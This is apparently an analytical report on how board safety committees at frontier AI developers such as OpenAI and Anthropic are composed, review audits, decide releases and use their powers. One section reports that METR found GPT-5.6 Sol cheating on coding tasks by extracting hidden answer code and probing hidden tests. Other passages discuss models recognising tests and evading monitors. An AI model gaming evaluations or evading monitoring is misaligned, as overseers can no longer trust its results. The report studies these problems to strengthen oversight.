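Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, long enough ago to satisfy both exchanges' three-year rule. Neither he nor the Foundation said whether he still holds shares from that time when they announced his appointment. He was also one of the first trustees of the body that elects most of Anthropic's directors, and he founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. METR is now one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, so he may have to judge work by an organisation he helped to start.

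He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. The Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals protect the government's decisions from his tie to OpenAI, but as a committee member he might still hesitate to oppose a policy of the administration he works for. The recusals also deprive the government of one of its most experienced evaluators for the work he knows best.

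In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective guesses. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Few directors join a board after publicly saying that the company's industry is on a dangerous course, so his statement is some evidence that he is willing to disagree. It also gives outsiders a position to compare with the committee's later decisions. He asked them to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that they can verify.

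### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has tried to solve the problem of who appoints the overseers by letting outsiders choose most of them through a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the corporate form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to anyone for doing so. The trust is meant to supply that accountability.

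Anthropic's trust exercises its power through a single special share. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors but brings it no profits, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to replace enough directors with people willing to do so.

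The trust filled its first board seat in 2024 and reached a majority, four of seven, in April 2026. It chose Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the October filing, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They are well protected from removal, because neither the chief executive nor the founders can ordinarily vote them out. But a committee of two has no majority when its members disagree, and Narasimhan also has a global drug company to run.

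The trustees matter as much as the directors they choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, there are meant to be five, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Under the original design, they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. Other trustees have come and gone. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined in January 2026 and seems to have left by September. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying the trust needs people who understand geopolitical competition.

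In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This is a reasonable concern about the trustees' backgrounds, although electing directors takes less technical skill than reviewing a risk report. The trustees do have to recognise which candidates could review one.

A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, under a "failsafe" described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required majority was to grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out how little the public knew about this clause. If investors could easily assemble the majority, the trust would be independent only until it did something they strongly disliked.

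After the 2026 filing, the concern shifted from investors to insiders. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The seven founders therefore received one share, held through a company they jointly own, that always has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and both groups work for the company that the directors oversee.

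Amodei cannot do this alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which covers the final prospectus, reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the joint share and that a majority normally decides. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes the joint share back without payment 450 days later. The trust would keep its own share, so its position should become stronger once most of the founders have gone, which could take decades.

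Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Because the trust has power over board seats, Anthropic is a "controlled company" there and is exempt from some of the exchange's independence rules. The exemption suits an owner with money at stake, who has good reason to watch management closely. The trust has no money at stake, but the executives still benefit from the exemption. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used it to put Daniela Amodei, who is its president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations and governance.

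### Companies that a founder controls

At Meta and SpaceX, the person the board mainly oversees also holds most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board, runs the company and holds roughly 60% of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Elon Musk has a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026. A director at either company could have no job, contract or family tie there and pass every test in the table, yet still owe her seat to the person whose decisions she reviews. If she blocks a launch, he can vote to replace her at the next election.

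Alphabet is a milder case. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes, again through shares with ten votes each, so they can very nearly vote a director out. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot. Nvidia has one vote per share, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns only a few per cent of the company, so a director's seat depends mainly on large investment funds. Those funds are more likely to punish a director for losing them money than for displeasing Huang.

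Zuckerberg's and Musk's control of their companies has one advantage for safety. A founder with a voting majority can accept a costly delay that impatient investors would otherwise punish, and no hostile buyer can replace him with someone more reckless. But this control does nothing to check the founder's own judgment. If he is wrong about a danger, the committee can do little except object or resign.

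### Specialists and generalists

The chair and newest member of OpenAI's safety committee are AI safety researchers, whereas the two members of Anthropic's committee come from medicine, business and government.

Specialists are the better choice where someone must recognise a bad test. A director without research experience could easily miss an error like the blank survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no". Someone who has designed surveys would ask how many people answered and who chose them. Specialists also need less time to learn the subject. Christiano thinks fully automated AI research could produce more progress within six months than the past decade has, in which case directors who need a year to learn the subject would be too late.

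The argument for generalists is that a committee can hire technical advisers, but its directors have to supply the detachment themselves. Almost everyone who understands frontier models has worked for a developer, received funding from one or hopes to collaborate with one. Kolter, for example, co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests and secures AI models. Specialists may also share assumptions with the people they oversee, such as which risks are worth measuring, and nobody in the meeting would notice. Much of the work is also not technical. A director can ask why a finding is still open after three quarters, or who moved its deadline, without understanding neural networks. Narasimhan comes from an industry in which a regulator can reject a product after years of investment, so he has probably seen executives defend weak evidence.

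Still, generalists lose much of this advantage if they learn only from management. In the example of the 34 unrecorded agent sessions, the head of infrastructure would explain why the severity was only medium, but they would need someone else to explain why the auditor disagreed.

A safety committee could compromise by copying the NYSE's rule for audit committees, which requires every member to be able to read financial statements and at least one to have expertise in accounting or financial management. Every member of the safety committee would take a basic course, and at least one would be a specialist. The others might defer to the specialist on everything, though, and so miss whatever the specialist misses. Two specialists from different backgrounds would be safer.

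Not For Private Gain mainly recommends giving the committee full-time staff and outside consultants. The group believes part-time directors cannot realistically oversee thousands of employees working on a fast-changing technology by themselves. It also wants OpenAI to publish how directors with two seats manage their divided loyalties. It wants state officials to examine the company's decisions about who is independent and to require the committee to record its reasons in writing when it makes a decision. The memorandum already provides for annual training on the duties of each seat, but the company's own compliance chief will teach it with outside lawyers.

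Giving the committee its own staff would probably help more than training or disclosure, because staff could both check a specialist director's assumptions and explain findings to a generalist before management does. They would come from the same small field as everyone else involved, so some existing professional ties would remain. But if the committee hires them, sets their pay and alone can dismiss them, they would have no reason to fear the executives whose work they criticise.

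## How a committee reviews an audit report, step by step

Even a committee with its own staff needs an agreed procedure. Without one, management decides by default which reports the directors see, when they see them, and when a repair counts as finished. The most developed procedures come from auditing. The Institute of Internal Auditors' (2024) global standards for internal audit also cover what the board should do. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit listed companies' accounts, and its *AS 1301* lists what those firms must tell the audit committee. Neither document binds an outside auditor of AI safety, but a board can copy most of the steps into its own rules and the auditor's contract.

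### The charter and the audit plan

The board first approves a written charter. An internal audit team's charter covers its purpose, scope of work, reporting line and the support that management owes it. The Institute of Internal Auditors suggests adding how the team gets access to records and staff, and how it handles disagreements with management. It is best to settle both before the first audit, because after a damaging finding each side knows which rule would suit it. The board also approves the team's budget and authorises the hiring and dismissal of its head, the chief audit executive.

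An external auditor works under a contract. US financial auditors must set out the terms in an engagement letter every year and make sure the audit committee has agreed to them. An auditor who cannot reach an understanding with the committee should turn the job down.

Financial audits follow the calendar because companies close their accounts on fixed dates. A frontier developer's charter also needs a list of events that trigger a review between the scheduled ones, such as a new model, a serious incident, a large change to the safeguards, or a decision to give an existing model new tools. The charter should also name the person who decides whether an event qualifies. If that person is the head of product, they may often classify major changes as minor updates that don't trigger a review.

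Next, the committee approves the audit plan. Gomez and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the chief audit executive proposes which systems and processes to examine over the coming months, and the board approves the list. Financial auditors must likewise explain their overall strategy, its timing, the main risks they see and any specialist skills they need, and they must give the committee reasons for any later changes. They leave out details that would make the tests less effective if disclosed. This matters more at an AI developer because test questions that reach the engineers can end up in training data, and the model would then pass because it had been trained on them. Directors should know the kinds and number of tests the auditor will run, but they don't need the questions.

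The plan must also set the criteria for judging results. Because an AI auditor often has no outside standard comparable to the accounting rules, the committee should approve in advance what counts as a serious failure, how many failures are tolerable, and how to score doubtful cases. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be free to define their own measures, instead of only checking the ones the company has chosen. But management can then dispute those measures when it dislikes the result, and directors will find it harder to compare one audit with the next.

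To keep the plan from lagging behind releases, Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, with reviews after releases and incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. A committee could approve this combination once and then review only departures from it. Management requests to narrow the scope after approval should always reach the directors. The Institute of Internal Auditors lists such requests among the signs that auditors are losing their independence, along with restricted access, budget cuts and pressure to change findings.

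### Getting the report to directors unedited

The most common objection to board oversight is that directors learn only what management lets them learn. *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide from the National Association of Corporate Directors (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), calls this "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of the oversight. The guide was written for companies in general, but the problem is worse at a frontier developer, where the executives are often among the world's leading experts on the product.

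The usual remedy is for the auditor to send the full report to the committee and management at the same time. Management can still correct factual errors, but the directors see each correction next to the original text. Financial auditors must similarly give the audit committee a draft of their report, important written exchanges with management, and a list of errors that management declined to correct. They must also report any nontrivial error that the company has corrected but might not have found without the audit. By the same logic, a safety report should still mention a filter that the auditor broke and engineers have since repaired, because the company's own tests missed the fault.

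METR's work for OpenAI shows why the contract matters. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says there was an informal understanding that OpenAI staff would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions as a result of their review. But it also warned readers that OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same condition for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A company may have good reasons to control what outsiders publish, but those reasons apply much less to what its own directors read, so the contract should let the evaluator send them the full text whatever happens to the public version.

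Unedited reports are longer and contain more mistakes than edited ones. They may also describe attacks that still work, so directors might have to read them in a secure room instead of on their own laptops. Engineers may be more guarded with an auditor whose notes go straight to the board. Part-time directors will still need a summary, but the auditor or the committee's staff can write it and attach the full report.

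### When quarterly meetings are too slow

The PCAOB's rule requires financial auditors to communicate with the audit committee before they issue their report, but sets no minimum number of days for reading. A safety committee could set a minimum of, say, ten days and postpone the release decision if the report arrives late. This would give management a reason to allow enough time for the audit, since a late report would delay the release instead of shortening the directors' reading time.

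An auditor may discover a serious flaw the day after a quarterly meeting. Sandlin and colleagues doubt that directors can keep up with AI by meeting quarterly, and suggest that boards ask for reports every month, or in some cases every two weeks.

This would help, but 26 reports a year instead of four is a lot for people with other jobs, and staff who write every fortnight have less time to check each report. Directors who comment on every update may also gradually start running the company and end up overseeing their own decisions. It is probably better to keep routine updates short and save the directors' time for events. The PCAOB allows a financial auditor to take an urgent matter to the committee's chair alone, as long as the other members hear about it before the auditor issues the report. A safety auditor could have the same right. The chair would then have a good deal of power for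 a few days, so the charter should set a deadline for telling the other members.

Another remedy is to use the validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues want in every audit. A finding would lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds, and any committee approval that rests on it could lapse too, without a meeting. But a developer that adjusts its filters every week might then almost never have a valid audit, so the auditor would have to specify which changes matter, and some of those judgments will be wrong.

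### The private session and the questions to ask

The committee should also meet the auditor without management present. The Institute of Internal Auditors wants boards to meet privately with the chief audit executive at least once a year, and considers quarterly sessions a leading practice. These sessions often take place right after a normal board meeting. Making them routine helps, because if a private session is unusual, asking for one looks like an accusation. Executives would normally know about the session, unless it concerns misconduct by one of them.

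A safety committee would also need such sessions with the internal oversight team and the external evaluators, and would need to hold them before each major release. The internal team takes the greatest risk by speaking openly because it answers to the executives. To protect the team, the committee could require its own consent before anyone dismisses the team's leader.

Financial auditors must tell directors, without being asked, about significant disagreements with management, even settled ones, and about long delays, unavailable staff, unreasonable restrictions and too little time to do the work. Until AI auditors have a similar duty, directors will have to ask them about these problems at this point in the review.

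| Question for the auditor | An answer that needs follow-up |
|---|---|
| What did you want to examine but could not? | "We saw summaries of the monitoring logs, but not the logs" |
| Which version did you test, and what has changed since? | "The company has updated the filters twice" |
| Who chose the tests and the pass mark? | "We used the company's own test set" |
| Did you discard or repeat any runs? | "We removed 40 runs as invalid" |
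| Would your test have caught the problem if it existed? | "We have never tried it on a model that we know is unsafe" |
| Where did you and management disagree, even if you later agreed? | "We rated it high at first, but they persuaded us" |
| Could you have calculated the main figure differently? | "Yes, and the result would have been much higher" |

None of these answers shows that the audit is bad. An auditor may have removed 40 runs because a server went down, but directors should hear the reason and whether any of those runs contained a failure.

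Another common objection to a fixed list of questions is that it turns review into box-ticking. Experience with financial audits suggests that even compulsory lists do not work by themselves. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2024) reports that the regulator's staff were still finding many cases where auditors had not told audit committees everything the rules require. At smaller listed companies, some auditors had not passed on all the significant weaknesses they had found in the company's controls. The staff recommended standard templates that firms make compulsory and senior auditors check. Templates reduce omissions, but people can still fill them in without much thought.

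A committee can partly guard against this by choosing one result at each meeting and tracing it to the evidence. It might ask the auditor to open five test transcripts and explain how she scored them. Internal auditors must keep records good enough for another competent person to repeat the work and reach the same result, so a committee could occasionally pay someone to repeat it. These checks cost money, let more people see sensitive material, and take time the directors could spend on other findings. But staff who don't know which result the committee will choose have a reason to prepare all of them properly.

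### METR's three figures for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on the last question in the table. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then calculated the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can work without stopping.

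GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it put code in its draft submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored those runs.

| How METR counted the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
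|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given, as the estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each method has a weakness. If the model could have solved some of these tasks honestly, counting them as failures makes it look less capable than it is. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared.

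Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6. A director who saw only that number could reasonably think little had changed. She would not know that another scoring rule gives a figure more than 20 times as high, or that the model broke the rules unusually often, which arguably matters more to a safety committee than its time horizon.

Financial auditors face a similar problem, since companies can often account for the same transaction in several acceptable ways. The PCAOB's rule requires auditors to tell the audit committee which alternatives they discussed with management, what difference each would make, and which one the auditors prefer. A safety committee could ask for the same information about every headline figure. This would make reports longer. Directors might also be tempted to pick the number they like best, so the auditor should record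 its preference before the discussion starts.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But METR might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Directors who see incidents falling should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the monitoring against a model that is trying to evade it.

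### Management's response

After hearing the auditor, the committee hears from management, which may accept a finding, dispute it or propose a different repair. Under the internal audit standards, when the auditor and management disagree, both explain their positions, and the report can include a statement from each. The chief audit executive must give the board the facts of any disagreement that could hamper the auditors' work, so the directors can consider whether to intervene. Management remains responsible for carrying out the repair.

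Directors often lack the knowledge to settle a technical dispute, but they can ask what each side thinks the company should do. When the auditor and the head of infrastructure disagree over the severity of the 34 unrecorded agent sessions, for example, the committee could ask each of them what should happen before the repair on 15 January. The auditor might want to bar agents from production code until then, while the head of infrastructure might want to carry on as usual. The directors would then weigh a few weeks of slower work against the chance of a hidden flaw, which they can do better than they can judge a severity rating.

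Management will sometimes reply that nobody knows how to fix the problem. For example, no engineer can promise a date by which a model will be unable to recognise a test. Management still needs to respond to the finding, which might mean restricting what the model may do, adding a safeguard that works even if the test was misleading, or accepting the risk. If the company accepts the risk, a named executive should do so for a limited period. Otherwise the finding may stay open for years, and the company will have accepted the risk by default.

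### A release decision with numbers

Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that writes and runs code for customers, and expects 100,000 runs a day. The committee has defined a serious failure as the agent entering a computer system without permission. The auditor reports no serious failures in 300 test runs, and management summarizes this as a 0% failure rate.

After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that one run goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 go well is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper limit is the rate at which that second chance is 5%, and solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.0099. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. With 100,000 runs a day, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 break-ins daily.

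One per cent is the upper limit, not the best estimate. The true rate may be far lower, and other evidence, such as an earlier model's record, may make that likely. But these tests alone cannot distinguish a safe agent from a fairly dangerous one. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs, and so would break into 100 systems a day, has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions, and if one is wrong, the agent is usually more dangerous than the figure suggests:

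- Test runs resemble real use. If customers set harder tasks, attackers search for weak points, or the agent behaves better because it recognises the test, the 1% limit does not apply to real use.
- The runs are independent. If the auditor repeated 30 scenarios ten times each, the test may tell directors little more than 30 runs would. The limit would then be close to 10%, or 10,000 failures a day.
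- The auditor would have noticed every failure. If the scoring catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 2%.
- The 300 runs are all the runs. If engineers fixed an early failure and started counting again, the directors should know about the first attempt.
- Customers will get the version that the auditor tested.

The most obvious response is a larger test.

| Test runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at full release | Failures a day with 1% of the traffic |
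|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 1 every 10 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 1 every 100 days |

If each run costs $40 in computing and expert review, 3,000 runs cost $120,000 and 300,000 cost $12 million. A larger test is also more likely to find a failure. One failure in 3,000 runs would raise the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%, or 160 a day, but the engineers would have a case to study.

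The committee could instead require monitoring. A monitor that stops 90% of break-ins in time would reduce the worst case from 1,000 a day to 100. But somebody has to measure that rate, preferably on kinds of failure that the first test might have missed. Monitors also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly flags 1% of normal runs, staff will have about 1,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take ten people working full time.

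A staged release limits the damage while the company learns more. With 1% of the traffic, the agent would make 1,000 runs a day. Even at the worst plausible rate, it would attempt ten break-ins a day, and the monitor would stop nine of them. If the monitor caught no break-in attempts in the first week, or 7,000 runs, the worst plausible rate would fall to about 0.05%. At full release, that would mean roughly 48 attempts a day, of which about five would succeed. This evidence avoids the problem of artificial tests, although the first customers may not be typical of later ones. A staged release also exposes outsiders to the risk, including the owners of systems the agent might enter, who have not agreed to take part.

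The committee therefore has options besides approving or rejecting the release. It could accept a release to 1% of customers with the monitor running, ask for 3,000 more test runs in the meantime, and let the share rise to 10% only if neither the monitor nor the test finds a serious failure. If either does, the expansion would stop until the auditor had examined the cause. Committees' powers differ between developers, so the committee may be able to impose these conditions or only recommend them. The conditions would delay most of the revenue by a few weeks, and the developer might lose some customers to a rival.

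How many failures are tolerable depends on the harm each one does. Directors might accept a few intrusions a month if staff can reverse them within the hour, though the owners of the systems may disagree. If a single failure could help someone make a pathogen, this kind of testing cannot show that the risk is low enough. At 100,000 runs a day, testers would need about 110 million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that there would be no more than one failure a year. The committee would need other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, or evidence of several safeguards that are unlikely to fail together.

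### Following up the findings

After the committee decides, each open finding goes into a log. The internal audit standards require the final report to name who is responsible for each fix and when they should finish it. The auditors then track progress and confirm that the fix was made. *Audit Action Close Out* (2025), a factsheet from IIA-Australia, recommends monitoring each item until someone formally closes it, because a company that leaves findings open has wasted the money it spent on the audit.

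The choice of who may close an item is therefore important. *A brief guide to follow up*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, advises auditors to agree in advance who can close an item, whether a second person should check, and what to do about half-finished repairs. It also notes that some repairs need testing over time before anyone can call them complete. The owner of a repair should never be the one who confirms that it worked, because she has a deadline to meet and already believes in her solution.

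Suppose that in the example of the unrecorded sessions, the auditor's February sample contains 200 sessions, all with records. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of sessions could still lack records. That is a great improvement on 17%, but the auditor should also check any tools engineers have introduced since, as well as the one they repaired.

When a finding concerns a model, the retest should use new examples, because engineers may have trained the model on the ones it failed. The committee may also have to reopen a closed finding when a new model replaces the old one. The log should record which version the auditor tested, so that the committee's staff can find every conclusion that a new release puts in doubt.

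When a repair is late, the standards require internal auditors to get an explanation from management. The chief audit executive must judge whether executives have accepted more risk than the company is supposed to tolerate by delaying. The chief audit executive can only judge this if the board has said how much risk is tolerable. A safety committee could add fixed rules. For example, the chair must hear within a day about any overdue high-severity finding, and an executive who misses a second deadline must explain it to the committee in person. If a release depended on the repair, a third missed deadline could reopen the decision to release.

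Strict rules about missed deadlines encourage people to ask for distant ones. The auditor should therefore help set the date, and the log should keep the original date after management moves it. Without the original date, a repair that is nine months late can appear to be on schedule.

The final step is the minutes. They should list the reports the directors received, the main questions and answers, the decision with its reasons and conditions, and any dissent. The committee needs enough detail to check its earlier reasoning, because its members change and its subject changes even faster. Lawyers often prefer short minutes, though, partly because a court may later read them as evidence. In the release example, a note that the committee "discussed safety testing and approved the launch" would be useless six months later. It would be far more useful to record that the directors accepted a limited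 release of a particular version, after 300 clean runs, on condition that a monitor was running, so that anyone could see when the approval had stopped covering the model on sale.

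## What a committee may see and order at each developer

In the release example, the directors let 1% of customers use the new agent on condition that a monitor was running. Whether executives have to obey such a condition depends on the powers the company has given its committee. Developers set out these powers in committee charters, certificates of incorporation, contracts and safety frameworks, which are their published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards.

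### A scale of seven powers

Suppose an auditor finds, a week before a planned release, that the model's filter against pathogen requests stops working in long conversations. A committee could have any of the following powers.

| Power | What the committee can do | What management can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Be informed | Read whatever reports it receives | Choose what to send, and release the model on time |
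| Advise | Recommend a delay | Reject the advice |
| Demand information | Call for the full test results and question the engineers | Release the model while the directors are reading |
| Require a fix | Order a better filter by a set date | Release the model before that date |
| Withhold approval | Refuse or postpone its consent | Nothing that needs the consent |
| Halt a release | Stop the launch | Use the model inside the company and train the next one |
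| Halt training or internal use | Stop a training run, or cut off employees' access | Ask the full board to overrule the committee |

The powers near the bottom can cost a company more, but a committee may not gain them in this order. If a committee can halt a release but cannot demand information, it will rarely know when to use that power.

Directors can stop a launch with either an approval right or a power to halt, but the two differ in what happens when the directors do nothing. If they only have a power to halt, the launch goes ahead unless they hear about a problem, arrange a meeting and agree to act before the launch date. With an approval right, the launch can't proceed until they approve it, so executives have a good reason to supply the evidence early. However, directors who must approve every release may start to do so out of habit. They could also delay a safer model meant to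 replace a flawed one.

The full board already has all seven powers, but a committee has only those the board delegates to it. A committee that can't stop a launch itself can still ask the full board to do so, but that takes time and needs the votes of directors who may include the founder or the chief executive. The Accord's promise that the committee will ensure problems are fixed is hard to keep unless the committee can require fixes.

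### From advice to oversight at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the fullest public record among the signatories. It began in May 2024 with only the power to advise, and had 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science, sat on it alongside the directors. They knew the work better than outside directors could, but were partly reviewing their own departments. That September, TIME reported that several of the company's experts would leave the committee, along with Altman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor.

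OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the wider powers that the remaining directors received. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it receives regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. It approves the framework of criteria that a model must meet before launch. It can also delay a release, "along with the full board", until the company has dealt with safety concerns, but that wording leaves it unclear whether the committee can order a delay alone. The executives who brief the committee are the ones whose work it oversees, although its members are also supposed to have regular contact with the safety and security teams.

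Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests on a new model and send the results to the internal Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, or asks for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well the planned safeguards work, and how much risk would remain. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them. OpenAI's executives make the final decision.

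*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the framework's rules on the directors' role. The committee can see these processes, review decisions, and require reports from executives, which is the third power on the scale. The framework gives the power to reverse a decision to "the Board". Executives may also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which would leave the committee no internal recommendation to compare with their decision.

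### The memorandum with California

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 could have left the committee with no direct authority over the people who build the models. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and a committee of one corporation cannot normally give orders to another corporation's staff, even if the first corporation controls the second. The memorandum with the California Attorney General therefore required the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists many of the same commitments, but not this one.

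On the scale, this moves the committee from demanding information to withholding approval. How far it moves in practice depends on the memorandum's qualification that the right should be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. Under the April 2025 framework, executives made decisions and directors could intervene. If the contract follows that practice closely, the approval right may work more like a right to overrule. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give the contract to the Attorney General but does not require its publication, so outsiders may have no way to check.

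Both states also obtained a commitment that the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This matters because thresholds cover only the dangers somebody thought to include. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no threshold for persuasion, but the committee could still stop the release of a model that was alarmingly good at changing people's political views.

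The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Even if executives met all three conditions in good faith, the committee could still block the release.

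The committee can use these powers only if it knows what the company is doing. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly sends its own directors, plus any other material they get on AI safety and security. But if executives leave a failed test out of the board papers, Kolter will miss it too. The committee's right to require reports helps only if someone tells him what to ask for.

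Another clause could give the committee some technical help. The company must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the research, models and staff support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee might use this clause to have engineers repeat a doubtful test, although those engineers would still work for the executives whose claims they were checking.

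OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires the company's directors and the committee's members to consider only the mission in safety decisions. Because the rule is in the certificate, executives cannot waive it as they might an internal policy. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so the rule does not require putting safety above everything else. When deciding whether to delay a medical model, for example, a director may consider the patients it would have helped but not the lost revenue.

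The committee's approval right, like the mission rule, applies only to safety and security matters, so executives might never ask for its consent to a decision they classify as commercial.

OpenAI would find it fairly hard to remove these powers quietly. The Foundation must notify the Attorney General before any material change to the committee's authority, and disputes under the memorandum go to a San Francisco court. Abolishing the power to halt a release would arguably break the promise in the memorandum that the committee "will continue to have" it. The Attorney General is entitled to advance notice of smaller changes but has no express veto over them.

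### Training and internal use

Employees may have been using a model for a while before a committee considers its release. A committee that could act only at release would also have been too late to prevent the break-ins that began in test environments.

The more natural reading of the memorandum seems to be that the committee may step in before a model is released, although the text does not expressly mention halting training or internal use. The committee's authority covers safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Development normally includes training, so the approval right would seem to cover the start of a dangerous training run. But the most severe measure that the memorandum names is halting a release. An executive could argue that stopping a training run is more severe, because it might waste weeks of very expensive computing. A director could reply that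 pausing a run to add safeguards is milder than cancelling a product.

OpenAI's own frameworks also partly cover this period. The Preparedness Framework covers agents that only employees use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. It requires safeguards during development for models at its highest capability level, "Critical", but only before deployment for models at the level below, "High".

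OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, when it disclosed that its Astra model might already have reached that level in cybersecurity. The committee therefore had to supervise the riskiest kind of development under rules that OpenAI considered out of date.

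A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers internally used models only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. When this second document appeared in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

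OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the broadest account, covering research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, and the board committee may oversee them. Because the document uses "may", it is unclear which decisions either body actually sees.

OpenAI has also proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that this would ideally be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and is still working on a framework for it. A committee that had to approve each safety case would have real control over training. The outside assessors who began work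 at OpenAI in November are also examining training and internal use, as thezvi notes, so their reports could give directors evidence about both.

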